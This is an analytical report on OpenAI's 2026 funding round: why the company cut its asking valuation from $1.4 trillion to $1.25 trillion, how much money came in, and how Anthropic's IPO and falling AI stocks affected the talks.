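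### From the pitch to the lower price

In the week of 12 October, OpenAI met sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, and long-only funds, which buy shares to hold and don't bet on prices falling. Anthropic held its own investor day the same week, according to Free Press Journal. No report says that investors objected to the price at OpenAI's meetings, though they may well have.

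On Monday 19 October, Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic's IPO, which investors expected in mid-November. An Arabic version of the story in the Emirati newspaper البيان, *أوبن إيه.آي تسعى لتسريع جمع أموال قبل طرح أنثروبيك العام* (2026), describes an unusually fast round that could take OpenAI's valuation above $1.4 trillion.

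The valuation "above $1.4 trillion" that Reuters reported may be the same price Bloomberg had reported in September, rather than a higher one. Reuters didn't specify whether its figure was pre-money or post-money, and adding $30 billion of new money to a pre-money valuation of $1.4 trillion gives $1.43 trillion post-money.

*OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars* (Kitson, 2026) repeated the $1.4 trillion figure on 21 October. The article summarizes the Reuters story, so it isn't separate evidence that the price still stood that day.

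CNBC first reported the lower price the next day. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), appeared at 6:20 a.m. on 23 October in Beijing, so CNBC had published by 6:20 p.m. on 22 October in New York. Bloomberg reported the same price that day and put the cut at $150 billion. According to Dina, the Financial Times cited documents it had seen and reported that OpenAI had lowered the price from $1.4 trillion after some investors objected.

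| Date of report | Outlet | Valuation | Amount sought | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Bloomberg | About $1.4 trillion, pre-money | At least $30 billion | Unnamed people |
| 19 October | Reuters | Possibly above $1.4 trillion | About $30 billion | Two unnamed people, one of them for the amount |
| 22 October | CNBC | $1.25 trillion, pre-money | Up to $30 billion | Unnamed people |
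| 22 October | Bloomberg | $1.25 trillion | – | Unnamed people |
| By 23 October | Financial Times | $1.25 trillion | – | Documents |

The $1.25 trillion price is probably better supported than the account of how it was reached. CNBC and Bloomberg may have spoken to the same people, so their agreement on the price is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be. The Financial Times' documents are better evidence, although Dina doesn't describe them. A presentation or draft agreement would show the new price but would be less likely to record investors' objections to the old one.

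The Financial Times reported on the fundraising again on 1 December, this time citing six people. OpenAI's September plan had been for $30 billion of new money and a price of $1.4 trillion or more, but the company lowered its targets because too few investors wanted to buy, according to 金融界's *万亿美元估值遭质疑！OpenAI选择推迟上市，并缩减融资规模* (2026). This supports the October account of pushback. However, the explanation also covers a later cut in the round's size, and people who knew by December that the round was struggling may have remembered October differently.

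The reports establish only that OpenAI lowered its price after the pitch in early October and no later than 22 October. If Reuters' sources were up to date, the change came between 19 and 22 October. They may not have been, because people outside the main negotiation can keep quoting a price after the company has abandoned it.

US technology stocks also lost more than $1 trillion in value on 22 October, according to *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026). The fall probably came too late to cause the cut. By that evening, CNBC's sources were already saying the round was close to completion at the lower price, and OpenAI is unlikely to have renegotiated the valuation within one trading day. Nervousness earlier in the week could still have contributed, since Japan's Nikkei index was down more than 4% on the week by Friday.

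### The terms reported on 22 October

CNBC reported that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, not including the new money. Raising the full amount would bring the post-money valuation to $1.28 trillion. Dina and 凤凰网 both describe CNBC's figure as pre-money, but Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round*, wrote that the investment would bring OpenAI's valuation to $1.25 trillion, which treats the figure as post-money.

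The fundraising target had also become less ambitious. In September, Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI was seeking "at least" $30 billion, The Straits Times reported. By 22 October the target was "up to" $30 billion, and OpenAI had not settled the final size. Some of the difference may come from how each outlet's sources described the amount.

The outlets disagreed about how firmly OpenAI had secured its lead investors. CNBC reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment group. Bloomberg wrote only that Coatue was in talks to co-lead, and its sources warned that details could still change. According to Young's summary of the Financial Times report, Coatue and the UAE investors were "in discussion to lead". Calling Coatue and the UAE investors prospective leads on that date is therefore safer.

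CNBC's phrase "investors from the UAE" could mean one fund or several. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI talked to several UAE funds, including MGX, and to the American fund manager BlackRock. MGX had helped lead the March round. On 19 October, Reuters had named MGX and SoftBank as existing shareholders in talks to take part.

Wheatley adds that the UAE investors are believed to have approached OpenAI first, in September. If so, the investors who first suggested about $1.2 trillion were now preparing to lead the round at a slightly higher price. The other accounts of CNBC's reporting refer only to "investors", so it remains uncertain who made the first approach.

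OpenAI told investors on 22 October that it wanted signatures by the end of the following week, about Friday 30 October. The short deadline fits Reuters' account of a company in a hurry, although OpenAI described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a possible IPO, which suggests it was taking money because it was available. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI wanted to finish before Anthropic's financial disclosures led to comparisons between the two companies. Edward Best, a capital markets lawyer at Willkie Farr & Gallagher who was not involved in the deal, told Reuters that OpenAI may have wanted to set its valuation without a peer as a benchmark.

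One person told CNBC that OpenAI was also negotiating a commercial agreement for more computing capacity from the UAE. The summaries of CNBC's report don't include a supplier, price or quantity. They describe the agreement as an addition to the investment, but don't mention whether either deal depended on the other.

### What the cut did to the share price

To illustrate the effect with an invented share count, suppose OpenAI had one billion shares before the round and wanted to raise $30 billion by selling new ones.

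| | At $1.4 trillion | At $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $1,400 | $1,250 |
| New shares sold | 21.4 million | 24.0 million |
| Total shares after the round | 1,021.4 million | 1,024.0 million |
| New investors' stake | 2.10% | 2.34% |
| Post-money valuation | $1.43 trillion | $1.28 trillion |

The price per share falls by $150, or 10.7%. New investors get 12% more shares for the same money, because $1,400 ÷ $1,250 = 1.12. Their stake grows by about a quarter of a percentage point. If OpenAI had sold only the original 21.4 million shares at the lower price, it would have raised $26.8 billion, $3.2 billion less than it wanted. The percentages don't depend on the invented share count. With two billion shares, each price would halve and the stakes would stay the same.

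The $150 billion reduction therefore moved much less than $150 billion between the new investors and the existing shareholders. Suppose OpenAI was worth $1.4 trillion before the round. With $30 billion of new cash it would be worth $1.43 trillion, and the new investors' 2.34% stake would be worth $33.5 billion. They would have paid $30 billion for it, gaining $3.5 billion at the existing shareholders' expense, or about 0.25% of what those shareholders owned. If OpenAI was instead worth $1.25 trillion, new investors paying the original price would have lost about $3.1 billion.

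Existing shareholders had little to lose directly from a lower price as long as the round stayed small. In a $300 billion round, the same cut would have cost them about eight times as much. The price mattered more to them as a reference point for the IPO.

The cut still left the price about 47% above March's $852 billion, though the rise in the price of one share depends on which shares each valuation counted:

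- If OpenAI had issued 2% more shares since March, for example to employees, the same $1.25 trillion would be spread over more shares, and the price of each would be up 44%.
- The March valuation counts the shares that Amazon will buy with its conditional $35 billion. If the October valuation left those shares out, the right March figure for comparison is $817 billion, and the share price would be up 53%.

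On any of these counts, the autumn round was far from a down round, which would have required a further cut of about 32%. Nobody is reported to have bought shares in this round at $1.4 trillion, so the cut left no investor with shares bought above the new price. The March investors still had a large gain on paper. Young's headline, which has OpenAI cutting its "valuation by $150bn", could suggest otherwise, but the article makes clear that the cut was to the valuation OpenAI was seeking.

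The new price was also much closer to the investors' opening figure than to OpenAI's. Dina reported that investors had proposed about $1.2 trillion in September. The $1.25 trillion price is about 4% higher, or about 7% higher if the $1.2 trillion included $30 billion of new money. OpenAI gave up $150 billion, three-quarters of the $200 billion gap between the two opening figures. This comparison is rough because the investors who made the September proposal may not be the ones who objected in October.

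### Who proposed the new price, and in return for what?

The Financial Times reported pushback from investors but did not say who suggested $1.25 trillion. The prospective lead investors may have made it their condition for leading the round, or OpenAI may have offered it after enough investors said $1.4 trillion was too high. The first explanation is plausible because lead investors usually negotiate the price, but the reports of 22 and 23 October are consistent with either.

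OpenAI may have accepted the lower price to save time. It wanted to finish before Anthropic's IPO, less than a month away, and holding out for $1.4 trillion could have meant missing that date. The signature deadline became public on the same day as the lower price, so OpenAI may have offered investors a discount in exchange for a quick decision. It could also have wanted larger commitments, or wanted to avoid giving the new shares protections such as an IPO ratchet, which can be worth more than a 10.7% discount. The accounts of the October negotiations don't describe the share terms, so it's unclear whether investors gave up any protections when the price came down.

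The talks about computing capacity could have raised or lowered the share price. A UAE investor who expected to profit from selling capacity to OpenAI might have paid more for the shares than they were worth on their own. OpenAI might have accepted a lower share price to get cheaper or more reliable capacity. Saving 1% on the $600 billion of compute spending it had targeted in February would be worth $6 billion, more than the $3.5 billion that the lower share price could have cost existing shareholders.

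Coatue was still in talks on 22 October. None of the accounts mentions a supply deal between Coatue and OpenAI, and investors in a funding round normally buy on the same terms. If Coatue agreed to pay the same price as the UAE investors, at least one large buyer accepted $1.25 trillion without a computing contract.

The price then stayed the same while the round shrank. On 30 October, about when OpenAI had wanted investors to sign, the Financial Times reported that the company was seeking about $20 billion, still at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In the example with one billion shares, OpenAI would sell 16 million new shares at $1,250 each, giving the new investors a 1.57% stake. Even at this size, OpenAI had to give investors more time to sign up, 金融界 reported in December.

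## Why did investors resist $1.4 trillion?

The Financial Times reported in October that some investors had objected to the $1.4 trillion valuation, but the accounts of its report don't give their reasons. The explanations that best fit the dates are ordinary bargaining and the fall in AI stocks. Anthropic's IPO explains why OpenAI was in a hurry, and it probably weakened OpenAI's bargaining position. By December, investors were also complaining about OpenAI's spending and opaque finances. No source links the valuation to AI safety.

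A minority of investors can force a price cut, because everyone in a funding round pays the same price. Suppose some investors would put in $20 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, but others would add $10 billion only at $1.25 trillion. A company that wants the full $30 billion has to offer everyone the lower price.

### Anthropic wanted the same investors' money

In August, OpenAI seemed relaxed about Anthropic. Friar told staff that Anthropic might go public as early as September, and added, "That's OK, we are running our own race" (Tangermann, 2026, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*). By October, OpenAI was trying to raise money before Anthropic did. Reuters' sources said the two companies were courting largely the same investors, according to Free Press Journal. Some investors thought OpenAI wanted to secure money that funds might otherwise put into Anthropic's IPO.

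A fund choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October had a reason to want a discount on OpenAI shares. It could sell Anthropic shares on a stock exchange soon after buying them, but would have to hold OpenAI shares until 2027 or later unless it found a private buyer.

OpenAI also wanted commitments before Anthropic published its prospectus, whose detailed accounts would let investors compare the two companies and press Friar on any gaps. Edward Best, a capital markets lawyer, called the contest a "two-horse race" and suggested that OpenAI might want to set its valuation without a peer as a benchmark. 金融界's *OpenAI加速融资300亿美元，力争抢在Anthropic IPO前锁定资金* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report of 19 October, says he was commenting on a hypothetical situation.

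Colliander (2026) reported in *Investerare prutar på Anthropic* on 16 October that Anthropic had disclosed slower third-quarter growth at its investor day that week, which led existing and prospective investors to discuss a valuation of about $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion. On 22 October, CNBC still put the valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to 凤凰网.

Jared Carmel, managing partner of Manhattan Venture Partners, expected Anthropic to list at between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. He said Anthropic had to set a price that investors would accept, according to 字母榜's *估值暴跌3.5万亿，Anthropic错过上市最佳时机？* (2026). OpenAI was asking for $1.4 trillion, the bottom of that range, although Anthropic had more revenue and was reporting an adjusted profit.

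Lower expectations for Anthropic's valuation made OpenAI's price harder to defend. 字母榜 calculates that $2 trillion was about 30 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, and $1.5 trillion about 22 times. Applied to the $50 billion in annualized revenue OpenAI was showing investors, those multiples give $1.49 trillion and $1.12 trillion. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion asking price therefore looked reasonable when Anthropic was expected to be worth $2 trillion, but expensive once that figure fell to $1.5 trillion. The comparison also favours OpenAI, because its $50 billion was a run rate at the end of a fast-growing quarter, while Anthropic's figure is the whole quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

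Investors can hold out for a lower price if they know that a seller is in a hurry. An investor who waited a few weeks would see Anthropic's accounts and perhaps its IPO price, and would lose little unless the round filled up. Meanwhile, OpenAI risked losing the investor's money to Anthropic.

However, OpenAI had ample cash and could have abandoned the round. A short deadline also pressures buyers, at least when they fear missing out.

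OpenAI was still raising money when Anthropic published its IPO filing on Monday 26 October, four days before OpenAI's deadline for commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). Investors could therefore read the filing before they signed. The press had reported the price cut by 22 October, so the filing can't have caused it, but investors knew the filing was coming.

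Reuters' sources linked Anthropic's IPO to OpenAI's timetable, and only Best linked it to OpenAI's valuation. After Anthropic had listed, an investor in both companies was more direct, telling the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. The investor was speaking in December about the whole fundraising effort and may not have had the October price in mind.

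In its own commentary, the Financial Times was more cautious. It suspected that OpenAI feared becoming "the Lyft to an Uber", the smaller of two rivals in the same market, but thought it too soon to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes both remarks.

### AI stocks fell, partly before the cut

OpenAI set its asking price while the stock market was still rising. The Nasdaq, a US share index with many technology companies, reached a record close on 6 October, a week after Bloomberg reported the $1.4 trillion figure. Dina, citing Reuters, writes that it was 7.8% lower by 30 October. Some of the sharpest falls came too late to affect the price.

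| Date | Market event | Before or after the reports of the lower price |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Nasdaq closes at a record | Before |
| Week of 12 October | CoreWeave's shares and bonds fall | Before |
| Under two weeks to about 19 October | Large chip companies lose $1.6 trillion in combined value | Before |
| 22 October | US technology stocks lose more than $1 trillion | Same day |
| 23 October | Japan's Nikkei index falls by as much as 2.3% | After |
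| 29 October | Alphabet, Google's parent company, falls 12% | After |
| 30 October | Nasdaq falls 2.9% | After |

On 29 October, the Nasdaq closed about 5% below its record, and that 5% includes the losses of 22 October. The fall on 30 October alone accounts for more than a third of the index's decline from the record. The broad index had therefore probably fallen only modestly when OpenAI agreed to a lower price.

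Chip stocks are better evidence that the market influenced the price. The $1.6 trillion loss covers companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a common gauge of demand for AI chips. 金融界 reported it on 20 October, two days before news of OpenAI's cut. An investor meeting OpenAI in mid-October would already have seen the shares most closely tied to AI spending fall steeply.

Falling share prices can affect a private company in two ways. Investors in a bridge round expect to sell after the IPO, so they will pay less if they think stock market investors will pay less. They may also have less money to invest, because many funds limit the share of their assets held in private companies, and that share rises when their public stocks fall.

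A hypothetical fund with $91 billion in listed shares, $9 billion in private shares and a 10% limit on private holdings can add $1 billion of private shares. If its listed shares fall by 7.8%, the fund shrinks to about $92.9 billion and the limit to $9.29 billion. It can then add only about $0.3 billion, even if its managers like OpenAI as much as before.

Rising interest rates added to investors' resistance. Bond yields, the returns investors earn on bonds, had been climbing since September, according to 金融界. Dan Ives, a partner at Yorkville Ives, said a 10-year US government bond yield of 5% was one of the things that could set off another bad day for the market, Young reported on 23 October. When safe bonds pay more, investors want higher returns from risky shares, so they pay less for distant profits. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth $42 today to an investor who wants 9% a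 year, and under $39 to one who wants 10%. OpenAI is especially exposed because it expects to burn cash for the rest of the decade, so most of the profits its investors hope for are far away.

The IPO market was also weakening. The data center property trust AirTrunk REIT, the Nvidia-backed company Firmus and SoftBank's SB Energy had withdrawn or paused their listings by 20 October. Holtec, which provides services to the nuclear industry, had abandoned its US listing in September and blamed a "perfect storm" that included uncertain demand from data centers. With listings being cancelled, investors in a bridge round could wait longer than planned for an IPO. Investors familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the new money would also protect the company if its own IPO slipped past 2027, according to 赵's *报道：OpenAI 计划在Anthropic上市前加快融资步伐*.

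The Financial Times reported on 30 October that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI stocks sold off. 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026), published on 7 November, links the sell-off to both the smaller amount raised and the lower valuation. But it doesn't quote an investor on why the valuation was cut, and the sell-off had become much worse by then.

OpenAI's price didn't simply follow the market. The Nasdaq fell further in the last week of October, but OpenAI kept its price at $1.25 trillion and sought less money instead.

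Ives remained confident in AI as an investment despite the falls. "This will not be the last jittery moment," he wrote to clients, adding that AI stocks would be "the first thing sold every time" investors turned cautious. He was writing about listed companies and gave no view on what OpenAI was worth.

### Investors were questioning AI spending

Investors worried about how AI companies would pay for their data centers and whether the spending would ever earn a profit. In the week of 12 October, they reassessed the nearly $50 billion that CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, had borrowed to expand. On 22 October, Meta said it needed to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" for AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, warned that a "scarcity of capital" was slowing efforts to build AI infrastructure, according to Young.

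OpenAI was looking for money in the same market. Investors familiar with the company told Reuters that it needed cash to meet its large infrastructure commitments. Their remarks appeared on 19 October, before news of the price cut. The investors didn't say that OpenAI's cash needs made $1.4 trillion too high.

A company that will need much more money later is a riskier investment today. Someone who bought 2.34% of OpenAI in October would own about 2.1% if the company later issued new shares making up a tenth of its stock. OpenAI would receive cash for those shares, so the investor wouldn't necessarily lose money, but would if OpenAI had to sell the shares cheaply or spent the cash on computing capacity that earned too little.

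On 8 October, soon after OpenAI began pitching the $1.4 trillion price, news broke that its annualized revenue was about $20 billion lower than Axios had reported. This made the asking price look more expensive and, unlike the fall in chip stocks, gave investors a reason to doubt OpenAI in particular. The October coverage doesn't link the revenue news to the price cut, but the timing fits. Landymore writes that investors still remembered the discrepancy in December.

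The clearest statements about spending came from the Financial Times on 1 December. Investors were frustrated by OpenAI's opaque finances and worried about how quickly it was burning cash, according to Landymore. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) attributes their reluctance to OpenAI's need for cash and its valuation, which by then was $1.25 trillion. These investors were objecting to the lower price. Their objections would apply even more strongly at $1.4 trillion, but some of the evidence, such as OpenAI's third-quarter loss, was new.

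金融界's November article links both the lower valuation and the smaller round to worries about AI spending. It also mentions fears that the US midterm elections would create new obstacles to building data centers. The elections took place in early November, so their results can't explain the October valuation cut, though investors may have worried about them in advance.

### No source links safety to the price

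Altman had given safety as his reason for delaying the IPO, and OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. None of the reports on the price cut names either decision as a reason investors objected.

金融界's article of 20 October comes closest to making a link. One sentence lists concern about AI safety, along with oil prices and bond yields, as an influence on demand for technology stocks since September, but it describes the whole market, not OpenAI specifically. Young's article on the price cut mentions the withheld model only in a photo caption.

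Safety problems could still have affected the price. A company that holds back a finished model gives up the revenue from it, so a cautious investor might pay less for its shares. However, investors proposed $1.2 trillion only days after Altman's interview, when his willingness to stop development was already public, and the price they were offered in October was higher.

### The cut may have been ordinary bargaining

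Investors had proposed about $1.2 trillion in September. OpenAI asked for $1.4 trillion, perhaps to leave room to lower the price, as sellers often do, and the two sides moved towards a price in between. Investors may have objected to $1.4 trillion because they had never thought OpenAI was worth that much, rather than because anything went wrong in October.

The $1.2 trillion figure may not have come from investors. On 16 September, Hilotin's *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* presented it as OpenAI's own target. If so, OpenAI would have raised its target after the talks began and then given up most of the increase. The New York Times reported that investors proposed $1.2 trillion while OpenAI wanted at least $1.5 trillion. That account is more specific than a headline, so it is probably more reliable.

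The bargaining explanation fits the final price. OpenAI was negotiating at about 4% more than investors had proposed in September. If falling stocks or new doubts had badly damaged their opinion of the company, they could have demanded less than they had proposed. Their willingness to buy at $1.25 trillion also shows that some objections were to the price and not to the company. By 30 October, Coatue, Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz all planned to invest at that price, according to the Financial Times.

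But bargaining doesn't explain why OpenAI gave up so much. Meeting halfway between $1.2 trillion and $1.4 trillion would have led to a price of $1.3 trillion, or $1.35 trillion if OpenAI had started from the $1.5 trillion it wanted in September. It accepted $1.25 trillion. The fall in chip stocks, the lower expectations for Anthropic, and OpenAI's deadline all gave buyers reasons to insist on a lower price, and all three preceded the reports of the cut.

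Bargaining also can't explain why OpenAI was seeking only $20 billion, rather than $30 billion, within about a week of the reported cut. If investors had only been holding out for a better deal, the $1.25 trillion valuation should have brought in the full $30 billion. Many investors therefore either still thought the price was too high or no longer had the money to spare.

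## How much money came in at the lower price?

Investors had paid OpenAI about $11 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation by early December 2026, a little over a third of the $30 billion it sought. The money arrived on 6 November. CNBC reported $15 billion on 12 November, but on 1 December the Financial Times again put the total at about $11 billion. By then OpenAI had extended the round because it was struggling to raise the rest.

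### From the deadline to the first payment

OpenAI had asked investors to commit by Friday 30 October. That day the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was now seeking about $20 billion and that the first close would probably bring in less. At a first close, investors who have already signed pay for their shares, while the round stays open to others. Dina writes that people familiar with the matter also told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had raised less than half of the original $30 billion. They were probably counting commitments, because the first reported payment came a week later.

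*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that investors wired $11 billion to OpenAI on 6 November, according to Bloomberg's sources, and that the company could raise up to $9 billion more in the following weeks. The round could therefore total $20 billion.

| Date of report | Outlet | Amount sought | Amount raised | Status of the money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
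| 29 September | Bloomberg | At least $30 billion | – | – |
| 22 October | CNBC | Up to $30 billion | – | – |
| 30 October | Financial Times | About $20 billion | – | – |
| By 31 October | The Wall Street Journal | – | Less than $15 billion | Probably promised |
| 6 November | Bloomberg | Up to $20 billion | $11 billion | Paid |
| 12 November | CNBC | – | $15 billion | Unclear |
| 1 December | Financial Times | Up to $20 billion | About $11 billion | First close |

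CNBC's figure of $15 billion is hard to reconcile with the others. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) takes it from a one-sentence post on X, which doesn't distinguish between money paid and money promised. Investors may have paid another $4 billion in the six days after the first close, or CNBC may have added promises to the $11 billion already paid.

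The later reports favour the second explanation. According to Faisal, six sources told the Financial Times for its 1 December report that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion in the first close and was having difficulty attracting the remaining commitments. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026), published on 2 December, also said that about $11 billion was "already in", but it drew on the Financial Times too. That count could have missed a payment made after the first close, but $11 billion is the safest figure for money received.

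The sums buy the following stakes at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion:

| New money | Share of the original $30 billion | Post-money valuation | New investors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | 37% | $1.261 trillion | 0.87% |
| $15 billion | 50% | $1.265 trillion | 1.19% |
| $20 billion | 67% | $1.270 trillion | 1.57% |
| $30 billion | 100% | $1.280 trillion | 2.34% |

Investors in the first close own less than 1% of OpenAI, compared with the 14% that buyers agreed to take in March. The shortfall barely changes the post-money valuation, so headlines about a $1.25 trillion company looked much the same whether OpenAI had raised $11 billion or $30 billion.

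The $9 billion shortfall makes more difference to OpenAI's cash, though the company still had plenty. OpenAI expected to burn about $4.6 billion a month from April to December 2026, so the $11 billion it raised covers less than two and a half months, and the missing $9 billion would cover about two more.

### Who paid?

Deutscher writes that Bloomberg's sources did not name the investors who wired the $11 billion. According to other reports from 6 November, a group from the UAE, including MGX, was committing billions of dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing investments of hundreds of millions.

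An investment of less than $1 billion, under 9% of the first close and under 5% of a $20 billion round, would give Coatue a much smaller part than the October coverage suggested. On 22 October CNBC named Coatue alongside the UAE investors as a leader of the round, although Bloomberg described it as only in talks to co-lead. Coatue could still have led the round, since a lead investor can negotiate the terms without writing the largest check. It may also have planned a larger investment in October and reduced it as AI stocks fell. The Financial Times reported that some investors had cut their commitments but did not name them.

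SoftBank's reported contribution to the autumn round was at most one-thirtieth of its March commitment, whose last payment had fallen due on 1 October. The small contribution may reflect how much SoftBank had already spent on OpenAI rather than its view of the price.

If SoftBank and Coatue each paid less than $1 billion, other investors supplied more than $9 billion of the $11 billion. The UAE group is the most likely source of the bulk of that money. The Financial Times had expected UAE investors to be the largest backers, ahead of Coatue and three venture capital firms, and by December it had added SoftBank to its list of backers. None of these reports breaks down the $11 billion by investor.

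As part of the UAE investment, OpenAI would get an option to lease new computing capacity in the region, according to Dina's summary of the Financial Times report. OpenAI would not have to use the option, so the UAE investors had no guarantee of getting their money back as rent. That is a weaker assurance than Nvidia reportedly got in March, when OpenAI committed to buying more of its chips.

The Financial Times didn't list Amazon or Nvidia, which together promised $80 billion in March, among the investors it expected to take part. Deutscher lists Microsoft as a possible participant because it had joined at least four earlier rounds, including March's, but she cites no one who said it was buying this time.

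### Why OpenAI extended the round

Landymore writes that OpenAI had seldom had trouble raising more than it set out to since the release of ChatGPT. The March round grew from $110 billion to $122 billion within five weeks of its announcement. In the autumn, OpenAI cut its fundraising target by a third and still had to give investors more time to meet it.

The company had hoped to sell some of the shares to individuals, and Dina's account of the October terms includes a later offering to wealthy people at the same $1.25 trillion valuation. Individuals had put more than $3 billion into the March round through their banks, and another $3 billion would have supplied a third of the missing $9 billion. In December, a financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had expressed interest. The adviser also described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors to get the round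 done, Faisal writes. One adviser's clients are a small sample, and other advisers may have found more interest. But the remark about existing investors is significant because at least three of the six expected participants (MGX, SoftBank and Andreessen Horowitz) had helped lead the March round and already owned shares that would look more valuable if the new round succeeded.

Hesitant investors also had less and less reason to hurry. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was now aiming to list in the first half of 2027, and two investors told the newspaper that it might have to do so below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improved. Anyone who believed them could wait a few months and buy publicly traded shares at a lower price. If OpenAI listed at $1.1 trillion, for example, the $11 billion of shares bought in November would be worth about $9.6 billion, assuming the investors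 had no IPO ratchet or similar protection and the number of other shares stayed the same.

Some investors were wary of the whole industry. One told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble", and Landymore points to fears of tighter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections. OpenAI responded by repeating its third-quarter growth figures and adding that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of whom paid. Those figures don't contradict the investors' complaints, which were about the cost of serving those users and the price of OpenAI's shares.

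### Anthropic's IPO and its effect on the talks

OpenAI had wanted to finish the round before Anthropic listed. The first close came 12 days before the listing, but the rest of the round was still open when Anthropic set its IPO price on 18 November.

Two weeks earlier, that listing had looked uncertain. Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which several of its investors thought unrealistic. One shareholder suggested closer to $1 trillion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Deutscher cites. Nvidia then lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, which unsettled AI stocks further.

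Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold 980 million at $83, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). The company sold about 956 million new shares, and existing shareholders sold the rest. The IPO, the largest ever, raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79 billion went to Anthropic. Faisal's article puts the total above $100 billion, but 980 million shares at $83 come to $81.3 billion, which is also the figure in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

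The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, 17% above the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, which gives these approximate valuations at the other prices:

| Price of one Anthropic share | Implied valuation | Multiple of third-quarter revenue × 4 |
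|---|---|---|
| $70 (bottom of the first range) | $1.27 trillion | 19 |
| $78 (top of the first range) | $1.41 trillion | 21 |
| $83 (IPO price) | $1.5 trillion | 22 |
| $97.17 (first-day close) | $1.76 trillion | 26 |

At the low end of its valuation range, Anthropic would have been valued at about as much as OpenAI was asking investors to accept, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's.

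Anthropic's IPO price was above the range the company had set, and Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives called it a sign of "strong demand among investors". But the price valued the company at well below the $2 trillion that investors had discussed in the early autumn. The Financial Times argued that this shortfall had made it harder for OpenAI to defend a similar valuation of its own.

The first-day rise complicates that argument. At the close on 19 November, Anthropic's valuation was 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, up from 22 times at the IPO price. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was 31 times its revenue on the same measure. At Anthropic's multiples, OpenAI would have been worth about $880 billion based on the IPO price and just over $1 trillion based on the first-day close. OpenAI looked expensive beside Anthropic at either price, though less so after Anthropic's shares rose. An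 investor who expected OpenAI to grow faster could still justify the higher multiple.

Anthropic's published accounts showed third-quarter revenue 1,127% higher than a year earlier and an operating loss far smaller than OpenAI's. Landymore writes that the Financial Times noted OpenAI had lost more in that quarter than Anthropic had in its entire existence. Pritchard treats the accounts as the main obstacle to closing the round, because investors could now check OpenAI's price against a listed competitor's figures.

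There is less direct evidence that the accounts changed anyone's decision. Investors told the Financial Times that they disliked OpenAI's opaque finances, a complaint that probably mattered more once Anthropic had disclosed its own. OpenAI's target fell to $20 billion within four days of the filing, but AI stocks also fell sharply that week, and the report of the cut attributed it to the fall in stocks. By December the IPO price, OpenAI's losses and the weaker market were all discouraging investors, and no published report separates their effects.

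Anthropic's filing showed weaknesses too. The company had $6.2 billion of debt, was unprofitable under standard accounting rules, and had committed to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure through leases and other deals, Ortutay reports. Another account of the prospectus lists $518 billion of obligations, perhaps because it includes fewer kinds of contract. A fund worried about the cost of AI data centers would have found the same problem at both companies.

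Anthropic's IPO also took money that OpenAI might have hoped to attract. It raised more than seven times as much in one day as OpenAI had collected in the first close. Some of that money came from buyers who couldn't have joined OpenAI's round, because many mutual funds and ordinary savers can't easily hold private shares. But both companies were also courting the same large funds, and whatever those funds spent on Anthropic in November was no longer available to OpenAI.

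### What the new price did for SoftBank and Microsoft

The $1.25 trillion valuation was still about 47% above March's $852 billion, so it raised the paper value of the stakes that SoftBank and Microsoft already held. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, warned that the gap between OpenAI's growth story and investors' appetite would leave one "giant" with a "bookkeeping hit". The cut from $1.4 trillion can't have caused such a hit on its own, because nobody had bought shares at the higher price and so no shareholder had a reason to record its stake at that value.

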